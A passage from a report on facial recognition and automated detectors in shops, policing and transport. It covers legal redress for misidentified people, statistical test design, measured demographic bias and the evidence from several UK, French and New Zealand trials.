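British and EU law also give people a right to human review of some significant decisions that a computer makes alone. Shops say that their staff make the decision, so this right probably doesn't cover most removals. It is more likely to cover a door that locks by itself. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an alert that guards almost always act on might count too, but British courts don't have to follow that ruling.

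The EU's AI Act adds a right to have the operator of a high-risk system explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A single removal from a shop may not be serious enough, though a lifetime ban from a chain might be. The right depends on the Act's high-risk category, so people probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

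New Zealand's biometric code has applied to existing systems since August 2026. Organisations there have 20 working days to respond to a request for access or correction. If they refuse to correct a record, the person can have a statement of their side attached to it. This helps when the footage no longer exists and nobody can prove what happened, because later readers at least learn that the person disputes the accusation.

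### The American traveller scheme

Since 2007, the US Department of Homeland Security has run a redress programme, DHS TRIP, for travellers who repeatedly face delays, extra searches or refused boarding. They apply online with copies of their identity documents. If officials find that they have confused a traveller with someone on a watchlist, they issue a redress number, which the traveller adds to future bookings so that the screening system can tell the two people apart. This is similar to storing an exception for Ruth, but it uses names and dates of birth instead of faces.

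The department has said that about 98% of applicants have no connection to the terrorist watchlist. The scheme has worked much worse for people who are on the list, including those who are there by mistake. For years the government would neither confirm nor deny in its final letter that a person was listed. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that this denied Americans on the No Fly List a fair chance to challenge their listing. The government now tells citizens and permanent residents whether they are on that list, and sometimes why. It still doesn't tell people whether they are on other parts of the watchlist, though those who are may face extra searches whenever they fly.

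Police arrested Rahinah Ibrahim, a doctoral student at Stanford, at San Francisco airport in 2005 because an FBI agent had ticked the wrong boxes on a watchlist form. It took her nine years and a trial to establish that this was the reason. The judge compared information on the watchlist to a bad credit report that never goes away, because other government databases copy it. He ordered the government to trace and correct every record that came from the mistake.

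Removal from a list may not be permanent. In 2024 the Supreme Court let Yonas Fikre continue his lawsuit, although the government had taken him off the No Fly List eight years earlier. The government had promised not to relist him based on the information it then had, but the court held that that promise didn't rule out relisting him for the same kind of conduct in future.

### A procedure with deadlines

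A shop, venue or police force could adapt the timetable below. It is faster than the one the FTC imposed on Rite Aid.

| When | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| As soon as staff see the mistake | Ends the restriction, returns anything taken and tells other staff to leave the person alone |
| Before the person leaves | Gives them a written notice with a reference number, the reason for the stop and a phone number that someone answers |
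| Within an hour of a dispute | Suspends the entry at every site and saves the footage and till records |
| Within seven days | Has someone outside the original chain review the evidence and decide |
| Within a day of the decision | Sends the correction to every recipient and asks each to confirm it |
| Within 14 days of the stop | Tells the person in writing what went wrong, who received the data and what has changed, and pays compensation |
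| Three months later | Contacts the person, if they agreed, to ask whether it has happened again |

The notice should say what the person allegedly did, when and where, so that they can look for a receipt. Staff should hand it over quietly instead of reading out an accusation in front of other customers. The notice should also have a reference number linked to the alert. With such a number, Facewatch could have found the alert behind Warren Rajah's removal without collecting a copy of his passport.

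The reviewer shouldn't be the person who made the entry, anyone who acted on the alert, or anyone who reports to those people. DHS TRIP is weak on this point because its reviewers consult the agency that put the person on the list. A small shop could ask a trade association or another branch's manager to do the review. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter within seven days, the reviewer should delete the entry.

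If staff approached the wrong customer, the operator needs to withdraw the ban in writing and tell every guard who heard about it. Otherwise, the same guard could stop Indge again even after head office has apologized.

Compensation so far has mostly been vouchers of £25 to £150, which are of little use to people who no longer want to enter the shop. Long and Sinkevych both refused theirs. Chandler, Arizona, however, approved a $500,000 settlement over a misidentification by a number-plate reader, according to Crow's Nest's *Sainsbury's banned a 58-year-old customer…* (2026). An operator could publish a scale of cash payments that rise with the severity of the restriction, and also cover proven costs such as lost wages. If a branch wrongly removes one customer a year, a £1,000 payment costs it less than £20 a week. People who accept the money should keep the right to sue.

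### Would notice warn real offenders?

People thrown out by a guard already know that the shop has identified them, so a real thief learns little more from a written notice. The objection that notice alerts thieves is stronger if they are notified when they are put on the list, before any stop. A thief who receives a letter might cover his face or go to shops without cameras. This may be a success for a supermarket, since Sainsbury's includes offenders not coming back among the benefits of its trial. But it could ruin an investigation if police are quietly looking for a suspect.

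British law lets both companies and police withhold data if releasing it would make it harder to prevent or detect crime. When police withhold data, the person can ask the ICO to check that the police are handling it lawfully. An operator could also let a senior manager or officer postpone a notice for 30 days at a time, with written reasons, while the independent review goes ahead. The notice should leave out who made the report, because a cashier who reported a violent customer may be afraid of what the customer will do after reading it.

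Some thieves will dispute correct entries to get back into the shop for a week. The operator can refuse to suspend any entry a second time without new evidence. For entries about violence, it can also let staff keep watching the person during the review. For theft, the cost is probably bearable. Suppose 100 people dispute their entries, 90 of them are thieves, and each thief steals £20 of goods during the suspension. The shop loses £1,800 to spare ten innocent people a week's ban. That is £180 per innocent person, only slightly more than the voucher Sainsbury's offered Indge.

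## Measuring the detector's errors before installation

A buyer can find many of a detector's errors before they affect the public by testing it in the place where it will run, at the alert threshold it will use. The test needs to measure separately how often the detector misses a listed person or a weapon and how often it raises an alert about anyone else. Either rate alone is nearly useless, because a detector can get a perfect result on one by flagging everybody or nobody.

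### Stored photographs and live crowds

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face recognition. Developers send in their software, and NIST runs it on large collections of photographs that the developers can't see, such as police mugshots and photographs from border crossings. By 2025 the best algorithms missed roughly one person in a thousand when searching photographs of 12 million people. NIST tests every product on the same photographs, so a buyer can use the results to rule out weak products.

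But people in mugshots face the camera, while people in a shopping street look at their phones and walk behind one another. To find out how well a system works in those conditions, testers need a seeded test, in which known volunteers walk through a real crowd.

Essex Police chose Corsight's software partly because of its 2022 NIST results. Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, reports that at a setting where the software wrongly matched two white men once in 1,000 comparisons, it wrongly matched two Black women about 1.1 times and two white women 0.5 times. The force then tried the software on its own officers for two days in July 2024 and recorded no false positives at a threshold of 45. The National Physical Laboratory's later test suggests a rate of about one false alert per 8,300 people at that threshold with a list of 1,800 faces, so the two-day trial could easily have missed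 such errors.

### How the National Physical Laboratory ran its test

For the NEC software that London and South Wales police use, Mansfield recruited 405 volunteers aged 12 to 76 from agencies for film extras and from the police cadets. The test had four steps:

1. Testers photographed each volunteer in the style of a police custody picture.
2. Volunteers walked repeatedly past working police cameras in London and Cardiff on five days in summer 2022. They scanned a barcode after each pass, so the testers knew who had walked by and when.
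3. To count misses, the testers ran the video against a list that included the volunteers. Any pass without a correct alert was a miss.
4. To count false positives, they ran it against about 178,000 custody photographs of other people. Any alert about a volunteer was false. The testers ignored alerts about ordinary passers-by, because they couldn't tell which were right.

Four people in the custody photographs seemed to be volunteers, so the testers also had to remove their photographs to avoid counting some correct matches as false.

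Because the list is so long, rare errors occur often enough to count. Checking 4,000 passes against 178,000 faces takes as many comparisons as checking about 71,000 passes against 10,000 faces. The testers put equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women on the list so that its make-up would not favour any group.

At a threshold of 0.60 the software detected 89% of volunteers overall, but the rate depended on who they were and how busy the street was:

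| Comparison | Detection rates |
|---|---|
| Asian, White and Black volunteers | 91%, 89% and 86% |
| Men and women | 90% and 87% |
| Over 42 and under 21 | 93% and 84% |
| Up to 70 people a minute walking towards the camera, and more than 70 | 91% and 85% |
| Taller and shorter than 170 cm, on the busiest day | 91% and 77% |

The differences by ethnicity and sex were small enough to be due to chance, although the result for Black women, 83%, came very close to statistical significance. The differences by age and crowding were statistically significant. Most of the youngest volunteers came on the busiest day, when taller people could block the camera's view of them, so their height may have mattered more than their age. A force that wants to find missing children on a crowded street should therefore test with short volunteers, and may need to move the camera.

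The test conditions were still easier than those in real use. All five days were sunny, volunteers agreed not to look down at their phones as they approached, and their watchlist pictures were at most a day or two old, while a real one may be several years old. In a separate test of retrospective searches, the same software ranked the right person first every time, but the pictures were clear and mostly well posed. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the software would perform on a shadowy still like the one police used to search for Robert Dillon.

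### Why one threshold gives different groups different error rates

If the software's training photographs include too few people from one group, it may learn less about what distinguishes their faces. Strangers in that group will then tend to get higher scores, and more of those scores will pass the threshold.

A small difference between two groups' average scores can produce a large difference in their error rates. Suppose strangers' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and average 0.20 in one group and 0.25 in another. At a threshold of 0.60, the first group has one false match per 32,000 comparisons and the second has one per 4,300. Raising the threshold to 0.65 cuts both rates sharply but increases the ratio between them from about seven to about nine.

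South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, a report on London's cameras, cites a 2019 NIST test of 189 algorithms, which found that many were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black and Asian faces than white ones. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) found a similar problem in the software that searches Britain's Police National Database. The testers searched about 180,000 pictures for volunteers who weren't among them, so every match the software returned was false.

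| Threshold | Right person found, when present | False match: White | False match: Asian | False match: Black | False match: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 0.80, the false match rate for Black volunteers was over 100 times the rate for White volunteers. The exact ratio is unreliable because the 0.04% rate for White volunteers seems to come from a single person, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Women also had more false matches than men (3.8% against 1.5%), and people under 42 had far more than older people.

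A threshold of 0.90 removed the false matches, but the software still found 98% of Asian, 91% of White and 87% of Black volunteers. An operator can't fix this difference with a separate threshold for each group unless the software first guesses everyone's ethnicity, which would create new errors and legal problems.

In a retrospective search, a false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect. Who is harmed also depends on whose pictures the police search with. With equal numbers of searches for each group at a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches. When the laboratory adjusted the searches to match police arrest figures, their share fell to 9%. Reducing the software's bias alone would therefore not make the suspects it suggests representative of the population.

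The Home Office said it had tested and bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A small test can easily miss real bias, so this result is reassuring only if the test was large enough.

An acceptable average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. In its 2026 test of Corsight's live facial recognition software, the National Physical Laboratory estimated one false alert per 1,900 people at a threshold of 50, with 18,000 faces on the watchlist. That is within the College of Policing's suggested ceiling of one per 1,000, but the estimate for Black women was one per 375. A buyer should apply its limit to the group with the highest error rate, and test enough people in each group to measure that rate.

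### Essex's two tests and its pause

In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past Essex Police's camera vans in Chelmsford. At the force's threshold of 55, the facial recognition system identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the system identified 89% at the same threshold, but that test used 2022 video from other forces' cameras.

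The laboratory's figure allows a fair comparison between Corsight and NEC because both products processed the same video. The Cambridge figure is a better guide to what Essex will find because the researchers tested the vans as well as the software. A force that planned its operations around 89% could wrongly conclude that a wanted man had probably not walked past.

The Cambridge researchers also found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people on the list than other people on it. In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Wilding and Booth quote one of the researchers, Matt Bland, as saying this meant an offender's chances of being caught by the cameras "are greater if you're Black". A system that misses more White offenders treats people unequally, even when its alerts are correct. The laboratory found a similar gap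 between Black men (94%) and White men (86%), which could have been due to chance.

Essex paused its deployments on 26 August 2025. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says the force had identified "potential accuracy and bias risks". Jennings gives the Cambridge findings as one reason and three false alerts in nine days as another:

- On 18 August the system accepted a tiny, low-quality picture that it should have rejected.
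- On 23 August a lookalike scored 55.19, just above the threshold.
- On 26 August someone scored 75.46 against a side view of a missing child.

In the laboratory's test, no false alert scored above 61. But the test's list consisted of custody photographs, whereas Essex's list included whatever picture was available of a missing child. A test should therefore include the worst pictures the operator would accept, or the operator should stop accepting them. Essex now requires a face on the list to be at least 100 pixels wide.

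The force resumed in April 2026 and kept the threshold at 55. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says neither study found that the software disproportionately flags the wrong people. That is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge report. According to Wilding and Booth, the report noted that four of the six people misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of participants were. If everyone had the same chance of a false match, at least four of six would be Black only about 4% of the time. Six people are too few to measure the difference in error rates, but the result is a good reason to test more.

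Essex also cites advice that lowering the threshold to 51 would find 1.7% more people but increase false alarms by 0.23%. The 0.23% figure appears to come from the laboratory's list of 180,000 faces. Essex's lists average about 2,000, so the increase would be closer to 0.003%, or one extra false alert per 39,000 people. Even then, lowering the threshold might not be worthwhile. Corsight has also changed the algorithm in response to the Cambridge results, so the force needs to check that the test results still apply to the version it runs.

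### How many passes are enough

If each pass has a probability *p* of producing an error, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent passes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is about 3/*n*, the rule used earlier for trials without errors. To show that a system raises fewer than one false alert per 100,000 people, a tester therefore needs about 300,000 passes without an error. The number rises to about 474,000 if one error occurs and about 630,000 if two occur.

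A street with 30,000 passers-by a day would provide 300,000 passes in ten days. The tester could use a list of consenting volunteers who are all known to be somewhere else, so that every alert is false. Because the test scans the public, the operator would need a lawful basis for it, as for real use.

Measuring the miss rate takes far fewer passes, because buyers don't usually demand such a low rate. If a detector catches 95% of weapons, the chance that it catches 59 in a row is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. Fifty-nine detections without a miss therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the detector catches at least 95% of weapons. If it misses one, the tester needs 93 passes in total to show the same detection rate. Showing a 99% detection rate takes 299 passes without a miss.

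These numbers assume that the passes are independent, which they aren't if the same people walk past repeatedly. A buyer learns much more from 59 volunteers walking past once each than from one volunteer walking past 59 times. In the Corsight test at threshold 55, the published rates imply that one Black woman caused five of the seven false alerts. The laboratory's reported uncertainty in its detection rate also implies that its roughly 4,000 passes gave only as much information as about 1,200 independent ones.

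The same arithmetic applies to police claims about live use. Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate after it scanned 180,000 faces and raised 61 alerts, all correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Even so, up to 3/61, or about 5%, of the system's alerts could be false in the long run.

Essex had one false alert among its first 61. If Sussex's system had the same error rate, it would get 61 correct alerts in a row more than a third of the time. Sussex's good record doesn't show that its system is better than Essex's, or how many listed people walked past unnoticed.

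Essex has since had a longer run without a false alert, with 353,000 faces scanned and 173 alerts between April and late July 2026, according to a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. If officers judged every alert correctly, these figures are enough to show a rate below one false alert per 100,000 faces, but the true share of alerts that are false could still be as high as 1.7%.

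### Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts

In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's cameras falsely flagged ten people, eight of whom were Black. The force told the BBC that this was "based on a very small sample size" and that any imbalances were not statistically significant. Big Brother Watch called the result "disturbing".

Ten cases can be enough to reveal a large difference. The calculation depends on what share of the people walking past were Black, assuming that everyone had the same chance of a false alert:

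| Black share of passers-by | Chance that at least eight of ten false alerts concern Black people |
|---|---|
| 13.5% (London's population in 2021) | about 1 in 260,000 |
| 30% | about 1 in 630 |
| 50% | about 1 in 18 |

The force's defence therefore holds only if about half the people who passed its cameras were Black. South East Londoner reported that almost half of the force's 2025 deployments were in wards with a higher Black population than the London average, but the Black share of those wards' populations could still be well below 50%. Checking what share of the crowd in sample footage was Black would help to settle this.

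A real racial imbalance in false alerts can come from who is on the watchlist rather than from bias in the software. Most false matches are between people of the same ethnicity and sex, so a watchlist with many Black people on it will produce more false alerts about Black passers-by. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch argues that the watchlist disproportionately targets ethnic minorities.

Mansfield's test avoided this problem by using a balanced list. At a threshold of 0.56, 22 of the 33 volunteers with false matches were Black and three were White, although White volunteers made 45% of the passes. At 0.60, with the settings that found 89% of listed people, none of the seven volunteers with false matches was White. That would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. However, Mansfield didn't find a significant imbalance at that threshold, and choosing a comparison after seeing the results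 makes a fluke more likely.

The software therefore probably contributes to the imbalance in London, but the public figures don't show how much. This matters because a higher threshold would reduce the software's errors, but the police would have to change whom they list or where they put the cameras to correct the rest. The system falsely flagged only ten people in a year, among more than three million faces scanned, though that number will grow if the force scans more people.

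### Testing weapon detectors

A weapon detector needs one test with weapons and another with things people normally carry. The lists below draw on mistakes in earlier cases and on common ways of hiding a weapon.

| | Walk-through scanner | Gun detection on video |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless objects | Laptops, umbrellas, metal water bottles, ring binders, battery packs, glasses cases, tools, musical instruments, crutches, wheelchairs and pushchairs | Phones, crisp packets, umbrellas, cordless drills, musical instruments, toy guns and black gloves |
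| Weapons | Small and large pistols, a rifle taken apart, and short and long knives, including ceramic ones | Pistols and rifles of different sizes and colours |
| How people carry them | At the waist, ankle, armpit and small of the back; in a bag, beside a laptop | Raised, held against the leg, partly under a coat or half hidden by a hand |
| Conditions | One person at a time, groups, fast and slow walkers, a full queue | Dusk, glare, rain, shadows, crowds and the far edge of each camera's view |

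Testing a gun beside a laptop is especially important, because a scanner trained not to alarm on laptops may miss the gun too. The tester should report results separately for each combination of weapon and position. If a venue tests five weapons in four positions, with 59 passes for each combination, it needs 1,180 passes, which take a little over three hours at six passes a minute.

To estimate the false positive rate, the venue can scan 1,000 ordinary visitors and search everyone the scanner flags. If it flags 50 people with nothing dangerous, the true rate is probably between about 4% and 7%. A school should do this on a normal morning, when pupils are carrying their laptops, and not in the holidays with a few staff.

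Testers should use deactivated weapons or replicas with the same metal content. They should test video detection when the building is empty, warn the police, and disconnect the alerts from anyone who might send armed officers.

### What standards require and who should run the test

The National Physical Laboratory followed ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for testing biometric systems. The standard explains how to design a test and report both kinds of error, but it doesn't set a pass mark. Corsight is also certified under ISO 42001, which covers how a company manages its AI, but the certificate doesn't show how often the software recognises the right face.

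Jennings says British police have no agreed national standard for live facial recognition and, until very recently, had no nationally approved test for it. The American National Institute of Justice published a standard for metal detectors in 2003 that uses test objects representing handguns, knives and smaller items. Gun detection on video seems to have no equivalent public standard. Once the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply, suppliers there will have to test against measures chosen in advance and state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

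An independent laboratory should run the test, and the buyer should set the pass mark before seeing any results. The supplier can install and adjust the equipment, but it shouldn't choose the volunteers, the objects or the results to report. One supplier, Evolv, helped design a test that it advertised as fully independent.

The tester also has to use the version the buyer will run. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says the Police National Database was still using a 2020 version of its search software, although the supplier had updated it several times. Good test results for a newer version would not have protected anyone in that database. The contract should require a new test after any change to the algorithm, and a shorter one after a change to the cameras.

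The results should go to the regulator as well as the buyer. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says it learned of the database's bias only about a week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Wilding and Boffey report that the bias had been known for over a year. Publishing the full results would also let other buyers of the same software learn of such problems before they install it.

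A single shop can't afford a test with 400 volunteers. A retail chain or trade association could pay for one large test of the software, and each shop could then run a small test with 59 volunteers at its own door. If the camera misses several of them, the shop knows that the laboratory's figure doesn't apply there.

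## Rehearsing the response and monitoring live use

A laboratory test ends when the detector raises an alert, but in live use the response also depends on reviewers, phones, radios and doors. A failure in any of them can hurt someone even if the detector works exactly as it did in the test.

Cancelling an alert is especially likely to fail, because everyone who received the alert must also receive the cancellation. Suppose an alert goes to 15 people, as it did at Kenwood High School, and each has a 98% chance of noticing that a reviewer has cancelled it. The chance that all 15 notice is 0.98^15, or 74%. About one time in four, at least one person would miss the cancellation and might call the police.

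### A year at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL) tried behaviour detection at Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London, from October 2022 to September 2023. Software analysed images from the station's existing cameras, which were about 20 years old, and alerted supervisors to things such as people on the track, people lingering on benches and unattended bags. It didn't use facial recognition. TfL's official review, *Smart Stations*, reports over 44,000 alerts, including those that staff set off in simulations.

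Several faults had nothing to do with the software's accuracy. A test of the fire panel cut the power, and TfL discovered that nobody had installed the backup supply as planned. A broken processor stopped some alerts from appearing, which looks the same on a supervisor's screen as a quiet station. The system was also offline for several days because its router's SIM card had used up its data allowance.

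Supervisors received about 55 alerts a day and acknowledged just over 60% of them, some only hours or days later. TfL then set the system to acknowledge any alert automatically after an hour, which shortened the average response time without making anyone respond sooner. Staff also got TfL to turn off the litter alerts, which were accurate but annoying, and the alerts for e-scooters, which the software confused with children's scooters.

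The fare evasion alerts worked out better because TfL had agreed with the unions not to send them to station staff, who might have faced violence if they confronted people. There were over 26,000 of these alerts, and the project team noticed that many of the "tailgaters" were parents with children on the school run. The team then set the software to ignore anyone shorter than the gate. If staff had received the alerts from the first day, they might have stopped many families.

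TfL had promised to blur all faces and delete images after 14 days, but during a six-month extension it unblurred the faces of suspected fare evaders and planned to keep pictures of repeat offenders for longer. Staff filed too few reports to build a case against anyone. TfL had no comparison station, so the trial can't show whether the system reduced crime or injuries.

### Introducing a detector in stages

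An operator can deliberately gain the benefit of TfL's unsent alerts by starting with silent running, in which the system logs alerts but nobody acts on them. The figures below are suggestions. The operator should write its own into the project approval, so that a manager can't skip a stage because the equipment has already cost a lot.

| Stage | What happens to an alert | Condition for moving up |
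|---|---|---|
| 1. Silent running | An analyst reviews it the next day | Four weeks, including the busiest day; false alerts no higher than planned for any group; cameras and network working 99% of the time |
| 2. Reviewers only | Trained reviewers answer it live but can't forward it | Reviewers answer 95% of alerts in time and reject enough planted false ones; the site passes two full drills |
| 3. Mildest restriction | Staff may approach the person and ask a question | Three months without a suspension, and evidence that a question isn't enough |
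| 4. Each heavier restriction | Staff may use that restriction as well | The operator sets new conditions each time |

If a shop had no detector before, silent running leaves its customers no less safe than they were, even when the system spots a dangerous person and nobody reacts. A venue with a new scanner can keep searching bags as usual and compare the results with the scanner's alerts. A gun detector should start at the second stage, and a reviewer who can plainly see a gun should call the police, as any employee watching the cameras would.

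Anyone on duty should be able to return the system to the second stage at once, but moving it back up should require a written decision from someone who doesn't run the system.

### A full drill

The drill tests the response, so if the detector ignores the harmless object, the tester enters the alert by hand. The reviewers know that a drill is under way but not what will happen in it.

| Event | What should happen | What to time |
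|---|---|---|
| A volunteer carries a black umbrella past a camera, and a reviewer with secret instructions confirms it as a gun | Responders get the picture and set off, and doors lock against entry only | From alert to first movement |
| Halfway there, a second reviewer cancels the alert | Every responder stops and replies | From cancellation to last reply |
| The tester disconnects the network | Exits still open, and staff pass messages by radio | From disconnection to first radio message |
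| A wheelchair user tries to leave through the gate | The gate opens and stays open until they are through | From first attempt to getting out |
| The fire alarm sounds during the lockdown | People can leave, and someone checks the cameras and announces what to do | From alarm to first clear instruction |

A second run should put the network failure before the cancellation, because a cancellation is most likely to get lost after the network has failed. The wheelchair user should be someone who uses a wheelchair every day, because a colleague in a borrowed one won't notice the same problems. The drill should take place without pupils or customers, the police should take part unarmed, and everyone should know a code word that means a real emergency has begun.

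Four measures matter most, in drills and in live use:

- **Time to cancel:** the time from the alert until the last responder confirms that they have stopped. By this measure, Kenwood's two-minute cancellation never finished.
- **Receipt:** the share of people with the alert who also got the cancellation. Anything below 100% is a failure.
- **Time to release:** the time from someone's first attempt to leave, or from the discovery of the mistake, until they are free.
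- **Innocent minutes:** the number of innocent people restricted, multiplied by how long each restriction lasted.

A false alarm that locks down a school of 900 pupils for 20 minutes takes a total of 18,000 minutes from innocent people, while Shaun Thompson's stop in London took 30. Adding up minutes shows the scale of mild restrictions that affect many people, but a minute at gunpoint counts the same as a minute in a queue, so the operator should record handcuffing and drawn weapons separately.

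### France's Olympic cameras

A French law of May 2023 allowed software to analyse live security video at large sporting and cultural events. The experiment was due to end in March 2025, and the law ruled out facial recognition. The Paris police, the railway company SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes took part. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, which shows why such software appeals to operators.

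The law also created an independent committee to judge the results. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) found that detection generally worked well for people in forbidden areas, movement in the wrong direction and overcrowding. Results were uncertain for sudden crowd movements, uneven for abandoned objects and guns, and very poor for fires and people who had fallen.

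The software led to very few interventions. The committee found it less useful where many police were already present, so the Games were a poor place to show its value. Its usefulness also depended on how long the operator had spent adjusting each camera and whether enough staff were free to deal with alerts. The committee had trouble counting misses, which seeded tests on working cameras could have measured.

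The experiment had no comparison sites. In *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, an article in the journal of the French Human Rights League, Dumortier (2026) notes that neither members of parliament nor the committee thought the software had contributed significantly to the security of the Games. The Sénat, the upper house, considered the results too limited to justify either keeping the system or dropping it. It saw a case for more testing, partly because all four operators had praised the technology and the committee had found no violation of civil liberties.

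Parliament voted for an extension in 2025, but the Constitutional Council struck it out because it had too little to do with the rest of the bill. The government then put an extension to the end of 2027 in its bill for the 2030 Winter Games, which the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, examined. A second trial won't settle the question if it is run like the first. The operators would need to turn the software on at some stations, leave it off at similar ones, and compare how quickly staff find the same kind of planted bag.

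### Face recognition in New Zealand supermarkets

The New Zealand trial came closest to a proper experiment. The Privacy Commissioner asked the supermarket group Foodstuffs North Island to test whether face recognition made its shops safer. From February to September 2024 the group used it in 25 stores and compared them with a similar number of stores without it, according to Scoop.

Each store kept its own watchlist, mainly of people involved in violence, threats or other serious incidents, and didn't share it. Two trained employees had to verify every match. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* reports 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208. The NZ Herald reported that staff asked the person to leave in just under half of cases and only watched them in about a quarter.

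Scarlatti, which evaluated the trial, estimated that serious harm, such as assault and verbal abuse, fell by 16%. It attributed about half of the reduction to staff stepping in and the rest to deterrence, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024). Staff approached the wrong person nine times, and in two of those cases they told the person to leave. Scarlatti attributed all nine mistakes to the human part of the process.

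Foodstuffs says its facial recognition system was right over 98% of the time. In *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial*, published by the consumer group Consumer NZ, O'Shea (2024) objected to an earlier version of this claim because it divided the errors by all alerts, although staff had approached only about half of the people flagged. In the final figures, about one approach in 97 was to the wrong person. The 534 unconfirmed alerts could include more false matches that staff caught or never followed up.

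O'Shea also doubted the early estimate that the cameras had prevented 130 incidents, because Foodstuffs had reported only 130 assaults and cases of abuse in six months across all 320 stores. The final estimate was about 115. If that was a 16% reduction, the 25 trial stores would have had about 720 serious incidents without the cameras. Both sets of figures can be right only if the trial counted much milder incidents, such as disorderly conduct, or recorded incidents far more thoroughly. Foodstuffs refused to give Consumer NZ its data.

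A fall from 720 incidents to about 605 is too large to be due to chance if incidents are independent and the comparison stores were of similar size. But one violent customer can cause several incidents, which makes the estimate less certain. The published summaries also don't mention whether the cameras were assigned to stores at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

The benefit may have shrunk since the trial. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) gives the evaluator's estimate that the system had prevented 369 serious incidents by July 2026, or about 16 a month during the trial and 12 a month afterwards. Over the whole period, the estimated reductions were 13% for serious harm, 23% for shoplifting and 31% for breaches of trespass notices. The last figure is hard to interpret because the cameras also change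 how many banned people staff notice.

The Privacy Commissioner found in June 2025 that Foodstuffs' facial recognition trial had complied with privacy law, given its safeguards. Foodstuffs raised the alert threshold from 90% to 92.5% during the trial and now uses 93%. But the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) advises "a degree of caution" about the results, because the software was not trained on New Zealand's population and might make more mistakes with Māori and Pacific people.

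The trial left that unresolved because Foodstuffs, citing privacy, had not recorded the ethnicity of the people it misidentified. One of them was a Māori woman whom a Rotorua store barred even though she had shown identification. The Commissioner now expects the company to monitor how skin tone affects accuracy and staff responses.

Woolworths New Zealand began its own trial in two Auckland stores in December 2026, after a 360% rise in weapons incidents over four years, according to News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026). At the Foodstuffs stores' rate of serious incidents, these two would have about 58 in seven months. A 16% reduction would mean nine fewer, which is close to the normal variation between periods, so the trial is large enough to rehearse the response but too small to measure the benefit.

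### The fall in crime in Croydon

The six-month live facial recognition pilot in Croydon led to 173 arrests over 24 operations at either end of the high street. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same period a year earlier, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people. One woman had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years, so the police probably wouldn't have found her that winter without the cameras. Some of the others might have been caught anyway, and the force has not estimated how many.

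The fall in crime is much weaker evidence. The force gives no figure for similar town centres without the cameras. If crime in those centres fell by 8% (an invented figure), the cameras could explain only about 2.5 points of Croydon's fall. The police also chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, and places chosen after a bad spell often improve anyway. They had already used facial recognition vans there, so the fall isn't measured against a period without the technology.

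At one arrest every 35 minutes, the operations lasted about 100 hours in total, or just over 2% of the six months. The cameras could still have reduced crime during the rest of the time if the people arrested were prolific offenders or if others stayed away. Police could test this by checking whether crime fell most near the high street and just after each operation.

The force has nevertheless cited Croydon in support of its plans for London's West End. It writes in *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* that "the results speak for themselves", but this is true only of the arrests.

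### What would count as a causal finding

Retailers' figures have the same weakness, including the 46% fall in theft and other incidents that Sainsbury's reported. The chain also claims that 90% of the people its system identifies don't come back, according to SC Media's *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026). That figure would be more informative alongside the share of shoplifters who don't return to stores without the system. If Sainsbury's relies on the system to detect returns, the 90% also includes any thief who came back in a mask and wasn't recognised.

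| Trial | Claimed benefit | Comparison | Could it show cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willesden Green | More aware staff | None | No |
| French Olympic cameras | Help in spotting some incidents | None | No |
| Foodstuffs | Serious harm down 16% | A similar number of stores without cameras | Partly; stronger if lots decided which stores got them |
| Croydon | Crime down 10.5% | The same area a year earlier | No |
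| Sainsbury's | Theft and other incidents down 46% | None published | No |

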